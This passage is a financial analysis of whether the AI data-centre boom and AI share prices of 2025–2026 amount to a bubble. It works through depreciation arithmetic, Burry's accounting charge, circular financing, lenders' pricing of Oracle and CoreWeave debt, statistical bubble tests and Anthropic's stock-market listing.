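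Ben Harburg of Novo Capital, who saw more of a bubble in data centres than in AI products, thought forecasts of this kind were overblown. He told CNBC that even Sam Altman would privately admit OpenAI needed fewer chips, less money and less energy than it had first planned, though this was a guess. If Harburg expected the industry to cut back, he was wrong, since the biggest companies spent far more in 2026 than in 2025. But he could be right that they will not earn the money back.

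### How $3.1 trillion of sales could pay for $4 trillion of data centres

Depreciation probably explains how Accel's figures can work even though the owners also have to pay for electricity and staff. It is the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. *AI as the 21st century utility?*, by the blogger mc, notes that Accel's slides spread the cost of computers and infrastructure over five years. Only a fifth of the cost of equipment bought in 2030 would then be charged by the end of that year.

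Suppose the owners spend $800 billion at the start of each year from 2026 to 2030. The table gives the depreciation they would have charged by the end of 2030.

| Equipment bought in | If it lasts five years | If it lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $800 billion | $800 billion |
| 2027 | $640 billion | $800 billion |
| 2028 | $480 billion | $800 billion |
| 2029 | $320 billion | $533 billion |
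| 2030 | $160 billion | $267 billion |
| Total | $2,400 billion | $3,200 billion |

With a five-year life, sales of $3.1 trillion would cover the $2.4 trillion and leave $700 billion for running costs and profit. The other $1.6 trillion would have to come from sales after 2030. This is a reconstruction of Accel's method, but it fits mc's own recalculation, in which shortening the equipment's life to three years raised the revenue needed by $673 billion, not far from the $800 billion difference in the table.

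"Pay back" is therefore a generous term, because by the end of 2030 the investors would not have recovered their $4 trillion and would have earned little for waiting. Forecasters who include a decent return estimate that much more revenue is needed. Gartner's figure below comes from *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026), and Bessemer Venture Partners made its own estimate.

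| Forecaster | Revenue needed | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Accel | $3.1 trillion in total, 2026–2030 | Apparently depreciation up to 2030, plus some running costs |
| Gartner | $8.5 trillion in total, through 2030 | Capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return |
| Bessemer | $3 trillion more each year | A 15% return on $6 trillion of working data centres |

Bessemer calculates that a 15% return on $1 trillion is $150 billion a year, which would require $500 billion in annual sales from a company that keeps 30% of its sales as profit. At the same ratio, Accel's $4 trillion of data centres would need $2 trillion in annual sales once they were all running. Accel's own estimate of the sales needed averages only $620 billion a year, partly because many of the data centres would open late in the period.

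Accel's 117 gigawatts of capacity could bring in close to $3.1 trillion by 2030, provided that nearly every data centre fills up as soon as it opens and prices hold. Accenture's *The new playbook to energize AI data center development* (2026) estimates that a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt AI data centre postpones more than $1 billion of revenue, which implies at least $10 billion a year for each gigawatt. At that rate, Accel's capacity would earn about $2.9 trillion if it opened at an even pace over the five years. Even then, $10 billion a year is modest for a gigawatt that costs about $34 billion to build ($4 trillion divided by 117), since Bessemer's rule would require $17 billion.

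### Where the revenue would come from

Botteri gave CNBC three sources: training more powerful models, using new AI services, and the spread of agents through businesses. The last two bring in money from people who use AI. Training brings in revenue for the data centre's owner, but it is a cost for the AI developer, which has to recover it from later customers or keep raising money from investors.

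On stage in Lisbon, Botteri compared the $3.1 trillion with an extra 1% to 2% of world economic growth each year. He said anyone who doubted AI could deliver that growth had no reason to build data centres, according to Teare in *Accel's Report Outlines The Race For Compute Amid Surging Values*. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year. An extra percentage point of growth each year for five years would add about $17 trillion in total, so the data centres' owners would have to collect about 18% of the gain to reach $3.1 trillion.

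William Nordhaus estimated that companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas as profit. That figure isn't directly comparable with sales, but it is a good reason not to treat economic growth as income for the people who paid for it. Accel stood to gain from optimism about AI, since it had invested in Anthropic, Cursor and the AI cloud company Nebius.

Many data centre owners sell to AI companies, which have to charge their own customers more than they pay for computing. Accel found gross margins of 7% to 40% at leading young makers of AI applications, against an average of 76% for established cloud software companies, according to SaaStr's *The Accel 2025 Globalscape Report*. Suppose all computing were sold through AI companies that had a margin of 40% and no direct costs except computing. Their customers would have to spend about $5.2 trillion for the data centres to receive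 $3.1 trillion. Companies such as Meta use much of their computing in their own products, so they receive their customers' spending directly.

### Michael Burry's charge

The day before most of the interviews, Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming their chips would last longer than they really would. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to *Tech investor Michael Burry alleges accounting irregularities at hyperscalers*. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and thought that some of them, including Oracle and Meta, might be greatly overstating their profits.

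Suppose a company buys $12 billion of chips and earns $5 billion a year from them before depreciation.

| | Chips written off over three years | Chips written off over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly profit in the first three years | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost still to be charged after three years | none | $6 billion |

If the chips keep earning $5 billion a year for six years, total profit is $18 billion under either method, but the cautious company reports it later. If the chips are worthless after three years, the company has made $3 billion in total. With the longer schedule, it has already reported $9 billion in profit and must deduct the remaining $6 billion of the chips' cost at once. The company's bank balance is the same in both columns because it paid for the chips at the start.

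Burry's figure comes to about $59 billion a year across the industry. For comparison, six of the largest technology companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta) generated $600 billion of cash from their operations in 2024. A correction of the size he proposed would reduce the industry's profits, especially Oracle's, but would not wipe them out.

The claim of "fraud" is harder to support. Companies disclose the lifetimes they assume, so investors who disagree can redo the calculation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet still stood by its assumption in October 2026, telling investors that servers and networking equipment generally had useful lives of six years, and data centres seven to 40. Burry's main evidence was Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years, but how often a better chip goes on sale doesn't establish how soon people stop using the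 old one.

### How long an AI chip stays useful

Estimates of a chip's life are mostly assumptions rather than measurements, and they range from Burry's two or three years to Alphabet's six. The consulting firm McKinsey assumed in its cost model that owners would replace AI chips every four years, according to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). Bryant's *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry's Fears* (2025) put the life at perhaps five.

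The disagreement is partly about what "useful" means. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to power and maintain, leaving its owner $1.70. Newer chips then push down the price of computing, and the old one rents for only 50 cents. The owner will keep it running because it still earns 20 cents an hour. An accountant could say the chip lasted six years, while Burry could say it had lost most of its value after three.

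The argument for long chip lifetimes is what mc calls a "value cascade", in which owners move old chips from training the best models to answering everyday requests. This works as long as there is enough of the easier work. In 2026 there probably was, since Microsoft could not meet demand and Anthropic paid a large premium for computing at short notice. Customers who cannot get new chips will pay for old ones. But the shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about 2029, when suppliers may have caught up. If they have, old chips that use more electricity for the same work will be the first to lose customers.

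A sharp fall in rents for older chips, while newer ones stayed fully booked, would support Burry's argument. If rents for both fell, the more likely cause would be too many data centres or too few customers.

### When a supplier pays for its own sales

Chip sales can also overstate demand if the supplier provides the money. Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence, the startup with no revenue, is a fairly simple case of circular financing:

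1. Nvidia committed $5 billion in return for a stake, and the startup planned to use the money for more computing power.
2. To do that with Nvidia's technology, it has to buy chips or rent them from a cloud company that has bought them.
3. Nvidia counts the chips as sales, although some of the money was originally its own.

Suppose Nvidia buys shares for $5 billion, and $4 billion of that comes back through sales of chips that cost it $1 billion to make. Nvidia has then spent a net $2 billion on the shares.

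Suppliers in many industries help customers pay. When a carmaker lends to its buyers, the demand is real because they repay the loans from their wages. The same is true of AI deals when the customer can pay from its own sales and would have bought about as much anyway. Anthropic mostly meets these conditions, even though Amazon and Google own stakes in it, because its revenue exceeds its total computing bill. Safe Superintelligence does not, because it has no customers. Nvidia's investment in the startup may still turn out well, but the startup's chip purchases are not evidence that AI users want more computing.

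The danger grows when many customers depend on the same supplier for funding. A chipmaker that sells $100 billion of chips and has funded $5 billion of those sales can absorb the loss of those customers fairly easily. If it has funded $50 billion, any fall in its profits or share price may reduce the money it can invest, which would reduce its sales further.

### Spending and cash flow in 2026

Accel argued in 2025 that the builders could afford the data centres because Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft would generate $5.5 trillion in cash from their operations between 2026 and 2030. SaaStr concluded that the companies would not need to borrow, but Botteri said the money would come from both cash flow and the debt markets.

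He was right to mention debt. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that capital spending was on course to take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow that year, and that a London research firm projected a $600 billion gap. The four biggest spenders expected to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*).

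The figures below are for July to September 2026 and come from Fitzgerald and from 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Growth in cloud sales over a year | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% | $220 billion |
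| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | 48% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | no comparable business | $135–145 billion |

Free cash flow avoids Burry's objection because it deducts the full price of a chip when the company pays for it, however long accountants expect the chip to last. Over 12 months, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Alphabet's had turned negative in the second quarter for the first time since the company listed on the stock market in 2004, according to Wealth Professional's *Big Tech's AI spending clouds the earnings picture*. Data centres do not account for all of the decline. Alphabet's third-quarter figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine, and Amazon's capital spending covers its shops and warehouses as well as its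 cloud business.

A company with negative free cash flow can still be making a good investment, because it pays for a data centre up front and rents it out for years. The evidence so far is better than Harburg might have expected. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold about $110 billion of cloud services in the third quarter, up from roughly $71 billion a year earlier, which amounts to an extra $157 billion a year. Meta's revenue, nearly all from advertising, grew at a pace that adds another $53 billion a year.

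Together this makes $210 billion of new annual revenue. Big technology companies had planned to invest about $400 billion in 2025, according to Bryant, which by Bessemer's rule required $200 billion of new annual revenue. The 2025 spending therefore roughly passes the test, but only if all the growth counts as AI revenue. That is too generous, because some of it came from ordinary cloud services and some from AI companies that were spending their investors' money. The 2026 spending will need about another $365 billion a year.

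Cloud profit margins are also encouraging. Amazon's cloud division kept about 39% of its sales as operating profit and Google's kept 36%, compared with the 30% that Bessemer assumed. But these margins depend on assumptions about chip lifetimes that Burry disputes.

Accel's $4 trillion already looks too low. Fitzgerald thinks the same four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. That would leave about $2.3 trillion of Accel's total for the whole world over the following three years, which is less per year than these four alone would spend in 2027. More spending also does not necessarily buy more computing. The first-quarter edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* reported that soaring component costs were reducing the capacity each dollar could buy.

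Companies would also find it hard to stop spending quickly. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had yet to begin. The total is more than five times its 2026 capital spending. Some of these contracts run for many years, but Alphabet will owe the money even if its customers need less computing than it expected.

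王 reports that the credit rating agency S&P expected six large builders (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta at least had more than $82 billion in cash and securities to draw on. Phillips nevertheless thinks the boom depends on investors remaining willing to fund it. Oracle and the chip rental company CoreWeave depend on that more than Meta does.

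### What lenders charge Oracle and CoreWeave

Oracle's operations and investments together used nearly $24 billion of cash in the year to May 2026, and S&P estimated that the deficit could widen to $42 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above "junk", the grade for borrowers with a substantial risk of failing to repay. Many cautious funds avoid junk bonds, and Oracle had $117 billion of bonds outstanding, so a further cut could force a lot of selling.

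Another measure of lenders' fear is the price of a credit default swap, a contract that compensates a lender if the borrower defaults. In mid-November, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $300,000 a year, up from less than $60,000 a year earlier, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). Dubitsky has long predicted that Oracle's debt will fall to junk status, and thinks its rating is six steps too high. The swap price is more useful than his forecast because it reflects what other investors will pay.

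Dubitsky also calculates that OpenAI accounts for roughly $300 billion, or about 45%, of the $664 billion in future sales that Oracle has under contract. Banks are exposed to this dependence through Project Jupiter, a data centre in New Mexico. Peck (2026) explains in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that Oracle's promise to rent the site helped its developers borrow $18 billion from about 20 banks. The project belongs to Stargate, a building programme led by OpenAI and SoftBank. So the banks rely on Oracle's rent, Oracle relies heavily on OpenAI's fees, and OpenAI relies on its customers and investors. By November the loan was trading at 90 cents on the dollar.

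CoreWeave is smaller and riskier. It had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, and that month it sold bonds yielding 9.675% (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). Yield is the yearly return to an investor who buys a bond and holds it until the company repays it. By mid-October the yield had reached about 15%, compared with 8.41% for the average junk bond (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026). In early November it passed 16% (Owen, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, 2026). At that yield, an investor would pay about 77 cents for each dollar CoreWeave had borrowed.

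The interest CoreWeave pays on those old bonds doesn't change, but new borrowing becomes much harder. Borrowing $10 billion at 16% instead of 9.675% would add more than $630 million a year in interest. A company that has to borrow to expand can therefore get into financial trouble even when all its chips are in use.

On 25 November, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record 1,314 basis points, or about $1.3 million a year for every $10 million insured, according to Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ*. In the headline, Prior puts the risk of default at 68%. That is about right for the next five years if lenders would recover 40% of their money and the price reflected only expected losses. But sellers of insurance also charge extra for taking on the risk, so the true probability is probably lower.

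Lenders had been much calmer in the spring. In June, the data centre builder Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a site that CoreWeave would use, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Some of the later rise in borrowing costs was unrelated to AI. Ma reports that the Iran war and higher oil prices had pushed bond yields generally to their highest in more than 20 years, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates.

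CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that the company had more than enough contracted business to cover its debts. In the week the bonds reached 15%, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that CoreWeave needed no rescue and that its cost of capital was falling. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips. He may have been thinking of other loans, since investors were mainly selling CoreWeave's unsecured debt, which gives lenders no claim on particular assets. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, considered CoreWeave one of the riskiest AI builders rather than a sign of an imminent crash, but he expected more of the speculative projects to get into difficulty if interest rates kept rising.

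### Delays and the shortage of electricity

Project Jupiter also showed the risks of building data centres. Local people had fought it since at least 2025, and in the summer of 2026 New Mexico's land commissioner rejected part of the plan. In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, reserving the right to delay payments because of events outside its control. The notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle said the project remained on schedule.

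Many other sites were also disputed. Teneo's *Data Center Flexibility* (2026), drawing on the research group Data Center Watch, counts $46 billion of delayed projects and 142 groups opposing data centres in 24 American states. The delays are a serious problem for the companies concerned, but the four largest spenders together invest $46 billion in about three weeks. Late construction can also be mistaken for weaker demand. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

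Electricity may limit the industry more than local opposition does. According to SaaStr, Accel expected the United States to be 36 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028. Accenture found that data centres' demand for grid connections exceeded what utilities could realistically supply in the next three to five years. In its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, the property company JLL expected roughly 100 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide by 2030, close to Accel's figure for new capacity, but thought the growth would require new ways of relieving the grid.

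A power shortage makes a glut like that of the fibre boom less likely, because companies cannot switch on data centres faster than utilities can connect them. Companies that already have power can charge more, but those that have bought chips and have no electricity lose money while they wait. If $12 billion of chips will be competitive for only three years, leaving them idle for one year wastes $4 billion of their value.

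Oracle sent its notice to try to avoid paying rent on a data centre it could not yet use. If Oracle succeeds, the developer will have to wait for its income while interest accrues on $18 billion of loans.

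## Whether the share price falls of 2026 show a bubble

Shareholders also lost confidence in AI companies that autumn. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was about 12% below the record it had set in October. The fall does not prove there was a bubble, because shares can fall that far when investors learn something new, even if the earlier price was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

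### How economists define a bubble

Economists compare the price of a share with the cash its owners can expect to receive. In symbols:

P = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + … + B

- P is today's price.
- C₁, C₂ and so on are the payments that investors expect from the company in one year, two years and every later year.
- r is the yearly return investors require, which is the interest on safe bonds plus something extra for risk.
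- B is the bubble, the part of the price that expected payments do not explain.

Dividing by (1 + r) converts future money to its value today. At a required return of 8%, $108 due in a year is worth $100 now. The terms other than B add up to the share's fundamental value, and if B is zero there is no bubble.

People pay for B, the part of the price above fundamental value, only if they hope to sell it to someone else, so they must expect it to grow. An investor who pays $20 above fundamental value and wants an 8% return needs that excess to be $21.60 a year later. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use logarithms to split prices into the same two parts in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*.

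Nobody can observe the expected payments or the required return, and small changes in either have a large effect on the price. If payments grow at a steady rate g forever, the fundamental value simplifies to C₁/(r − g). The table shows the value of a share that will pay $4 next year.

| Expected growth | Value if investors require 8% | Value if investors require 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $80 | $67 |
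| 4% a year | $100 | $80 |
| 5% a year | $133 | $100 |
| 6% a year | $200 | $133 |

If investors who require an 8% return lower their growth forecast from 5% to 4%, the share loses a quarter of its value. The same happens if they still expect 5% growth but start to require a 9% return.

Growth that lasts forever is an extreme assumption, but a temporary boom gives similar results. Suppose investors expect a company's payments to grow 20% a year for ten years and 4% a year after that. If they cut the first figure to 15%, the share price falls by about 32%, even though the company is still growing fast and no investor was counting on reselling the share.

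Investors can use the formula just as easily to defend high prices. An enthusiast can justify paying 50% more for the share in the table by expecting 6% growth instead of 5%, and it would take decades to prove them wrong.

Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and says that no statistical method has predicted the decline. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) recounts one of his examples, in which the economist Robert Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996 and prices then doubled before they fell. By Fama's standard, the falls of 2026 would be evidence of a bubble only if someone could have predicted them by a method that also works in other cases.

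Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, uses a simpler rule that doesn't require forecasting a company's payments. His investment firm, GMO, calls any asset a bubble when its price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation. (The standard deviation measures how far prices typically differ from the trend. If those differences followed a bell curve, prices would be that high about 2% of the time.) By this rule, American shares had been in a bubble for a long time by January 2026.

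The rule works only if the old trend still applies. Grantham acknowledges that a few of the 300 or so bubbles his firm studied turned out to be lasting changes, such as the rise in oil prices after 1970. Investors who believe in AI think it is another such change, and the rule cannot show whether they are right.

### What happened after earlier booms

Greenwood and colleagues tested Fama's claim on American industries. They looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years, both in total and above the market's return. The shares also had to return at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups. In 21 of them, prices crashed within the next two years, meaning they fell by at least 40%.

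The bigger the run-up, the more likely a crash was.

| Industry's return above the market over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. After a run-up, the industries did about as well as the market on average, because many of those that did not crash kept rising. Health shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. If half the industries lost 40% and the other half gained 60%, the average would be a gain of 10%.

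Even the 21 crashes were hard to profit from. On average, prices peaked six months after the industry first met the definition, and rose another 30% in that time. At those rates, a $100 share would rise to $130 before a 40% crash took it to $78. An investor who sold at $100 would have avoided a $22 loss, but the sale would have looked like a mistake for at least six months.

A crash was more likely when a run-up involved rising volatility, large sales of new shares, an accelerating price, or bigger gains for young companies than for old ones. In the American data, growth in an industry's sales did not help distinguish run-ups that ended in a crash from those that did not, though it had some predictive value in other countries. This weakens the argument that AI cannot be a bubble because its sales are growing so fast. However, 40 cases is a small sample, and four of them come from the same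 boom in the late 1990s.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the study with newer and older data. They found 48 run-ups between 1926 and 2024 and another 52 between 1871 and 1938. In both periods, prices were roughly flat on average after the run-ups. They conclude that a boom predicts bigger movements in both directions but does not reliably predict a crash.

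They also counted booms in the American market as a whole. Since 1792, there have been 394 months in which prices stood at least 50% higher than three years earlier. After 144 of those months, prices rose by another 50% within five years, and after 50 they lost the whole gain. A single crash, such as that of 1929, counts once for every boom month it followed, so these figures overstate the number of separate events.

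AI shares had not crashed by early December 2026 under either study's definition. The Nasdaq would have to drop to about 16,600 to be 40% below its October record, and it would have to fall by more than half to lose everything it had gained since its low in October 2022. Chip shares were closer to a crash, having lost a quarter of their value in October and November.

### Tests for explosive prices

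The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu devised the best-known statistical test for bubbles, and central banks use it to monitor markets. It relies on the fact that the bubble part of a price has to keep growing. Ordinary share prices wander up and down unpredictably, whereas a price with a growing bubble in it should rise faster and faster. The test has four steps:

1. Take a stretch of price history and estimate how each month's price depends on the previous month's. The key number is a multiplier, δ.
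2. If δ is 1, past rises say nothing about the next change. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive. At 1.02 a month, for example, a gap between the price and its starting level doubles in about three years.
3. Repeat the estimate for many stretches with different start and end dates, and keep the strongest result.
4. Simulate thousands of price histories that contain no bubble. If the real result is stronger than nearly all of the simulated ones, conclude that the price was explosive.

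*Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applies the test to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025. It finds bubbles in the index and in all seven companies' shares at some point in that period. From December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, it finds them in the index and in every company except Apple. *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026) again reports clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, and warns that people who own index funds are less safely diversified than they think.

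Chen and colleagues object that a useful new technology can make prices look explosive without a bubble. When a technology spreads, companies' profit growth speeds up for some years and then slows again. Investors expect this, so prices accelerate early. In simulations with such a technology and no bubble, the standard test wrongly detected a bubble in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the measure of price, when it should have done so in 5%.

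They therefore tried to remove the effect of technology first. They estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with spending on information technology, productivity and patents from 2006 to 2019, and used that relationship to predict its level from 2020 to 2025. Then they tested the difference between the actual and predicted levels. For the AI boom, the result was −0.275, far below the 1.81 needed for even weak evidence of a bubble. The index was on average about 17% lower than predicted. The same method did detect a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000, though the evidence was weak and depended on which years they used for the estimate.

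This adjustment has a weakness, because technology spending may itself be part of the bubble. Chen and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in that spending raises the predicted level of the Nasdaq by about 23%. If companies build too many data centres because investors are overexcited, the method treats the overbuilding as a reason for shares to be worth more. The result therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the data centres are the bubble. The researchers recognise the problem, and say their result puts a limit on the bubble but does not prove that there was none.

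Another problem, according to Sarkar and Wells (2026) in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, is that an older version of the test can mistake a period of large price swings for explosive growth. AI shares swing much more at some times than at others. The older version detected bubbles in 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies between 2022 and 2026. A version that allows for changing volatility detected them in six: Alphabet, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Palantir and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The threshold they used is fairly lenient. Prices without a bubble would exceed it about 10% of the time, so about one of the 12 companies would probably have seemed to be in a bubble even if none was.

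| Study | Data until | Nasdaq in the AI boom | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues (2025) | January 2025 | Bubble | Six of seven from December 2022 |
| Chen and colleagues | December 2025 | No bubble after allowing for technology | Tesla and Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | Early 2026 | No bubble | Six of twelve |

The studies disagree about the index, and even about Apple and Tesla. Their results depend on the sample as well as the method. Chen and colleagues tested the Nasdaq back to 1975 without adjusting for technology and detected only the bubble of 1999–2000, perhaps because recent gains look less unusual in comparison.

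An explosive price also doesn't have to crash. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, though elsewhere in the paper they give January to August 2024. By their figures, Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, two months after the later date they give for the bubble's collapse. They thought Alphabet, TSMC and Micron were still in bubbles when the paper's data ended, several months before the Nasdaq's peak.

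### Share prices after the Lisbon interviews

On 11 November 2025, when CNBC interviewed Kutylowski and Avoyan, the Nasdaq closed at about 23,468. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the index about 12% below its October 2026 record on 5 November 2026, and the level given below for that record is calculated from that figure.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Change since the interviews |
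|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2025 | 23,468 | |
| Record in October 2026 | about 27,600 | +18% |
| 5 November 2026 | 24,315 | +3.6% |
| 4 December 2026 | 24,187 | +3.1% |

Ma lists several scares during the climb to the record, including the war with Iran and a collapse in South Korean shares. Company profits kept growing, and prices recovered each time.

OpenAI's missing $20 billion upset the market on 8 October, and at the end of the month Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% and Amazon's by 7%, according to Hof (2026), in *On theCUBE Pod*. On 5 November the Nasdaq lost 5.5% and the S&P 500 lost 4.4%. The PHLX index of chip companies fell by more than 10% in each of October and November, and by a quarter over the two months, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

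The Nasdaq lost another 2.4% on 4 December. Nvidia fell 7.8% that day, and Oracle dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. The chip index fell 6.4%, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

An investor who sold because of the Lisbon warnings would have ended up with about as much money as one who held on. On the day of the interviews, $10,000 in a fund that tracked the Nasdaq would have grown to about $10,306 by 4 December 2026, plus small dividends. To match that, an investor who sold that day needed to earn a little under 3% a year on the cash, or roughly 3.5% counting the dividends. Safe government bonds paid about 3.5%. Tax on the sale could have left the seller worse off.

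The seller also avoided the worry of the autumn, but first watched the fund rise to about $11,760 in October. To do much better than the person who held on, the seller would have had to buy back near a low point or sell near the peak, and the warnings didn't help with the timing of either. In any case, Avoyan's complaint was about private startups, whose shares ordinary investors could not sell.

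Neither the 18% rise, which could have been a bubble still growing, nor the later fall shows whether the executives were right. Profits are better evidence. Euronews (2025) reported a week after the interviews that AI-related shares had produced about 75% of the S&P 500's returns and 80% of its earnings growth since the launch of ChatGPT. Up to then, profits had risen along with prices, unlike in a bubble based only on hope.

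But those profits depended on the spending boom. When Microsoft buys $10 billion of chips, Nvidia records the whole sale at once, while Microsoft deducts only the first year's depreciation from that year's profits. Their combined profits therefore rise immediately, even if the chips never earn back their cost. High profits are good evidence against a bubble only if the spending behind them can continue.

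### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public in the middle of the decline. It raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The first buyers, who had paid $83 a share, were up 17% at the close, but anyone who bought at the opening price was down nearly 13%.

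Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Private investors had valued it at $900 billion earlier in the year. The Nasdaq fell 2.3% on the same day, and American share indexes reached their lowest levels in seven months (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic's shares then kept rising. They gained more than 4% on 4 December, their seventh daily rise in a row, and set another record while most AI shares fell.

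Investors seem to have been choosing between AI companies. If they had lost faith in AI as a whole, Anthropic would probably have fallen with the rest. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, while Anthropic's had jumped in October. Some of the money and optimism that left OpenAI's suppliers may have gone to Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

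The listing also fits two of the warning signs that Greenwood and colleagues identified, because it was a huge sale of new shares by a young company whose shares then rose faster than those of older companies. Relatively few shares were available to trade, too, because Anthropic sold only about 7% of the company, and staff and early investors usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell. Until then, the most enthusiastic buyers have an outsized influence on the price.

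For Anthropic's new shareholders to earn 10% a year, the company would have to be worth about $2.1 trillion after five years. If investors then valued it at 25 times its yearly profit, it would need a profit of about $84 billion, slightly more than its entire revenue run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. That is possible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2026, but it leaves little room for a price war or another summer as weak as that year's.

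### How investors and central bankers explained the falls

Investors gave several reasons for the falls, and most of them would have lowered share prices whether or not there was a bubble.

Interest rates are the clearest example. The rise in bond yields that made borrowing harder for CoreWeave also raised r in the formula, which lowers the value of every share. This could explain much of the decline over the autumn, but it cannot explain the fall on 4 December. Yields fell that day after weak employment figures, and traders expected fewer rate rises in 2027. Technology shares in the S&P 500 still fell by more than 3.8%, while five of the index's 11 sectors did not fall.

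Politics seems to have mattered more on 5 November. Stanciuc connects that day's fall with the American midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. Such limits could affect share prices even if there were no bubble. Fewer data centres would mean fewer chip sales, so investors had reason to expect less cash from Nvidia and its competitors. Owners of existing data centres might even benefit, because they could charge more for scarce capacity.

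The share price of Alphabet, one of the largest investors in AI, fell because its search revenue was growing more slowly. Presumably people were asking chatbots instead, which would mean the price fell because AI was useful.

Accounts of the 4 December fall disagree about its main cause. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) leads with Nvidia's delay in filing its quarterly report, while 每日经济新闻 blames OpenAI's sales. Nvidia admitted a serious weakness in its internal financial controls and said senior managers had not disclosed relationships as its rules required. This gives investors a reason to trust its published profits less, though it does not establish that the figures were wrong.

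OpenAI's missed target is the explanation most relevant to a bubble. Investors who had expected its sales to keep growing rapidly had to lower their forecasts for OpenAI and for suppliers such as Oracle. But share prices fall in the same way whether investors had believed the old forecasts or had only hoped to resell their shares before the price dropped.

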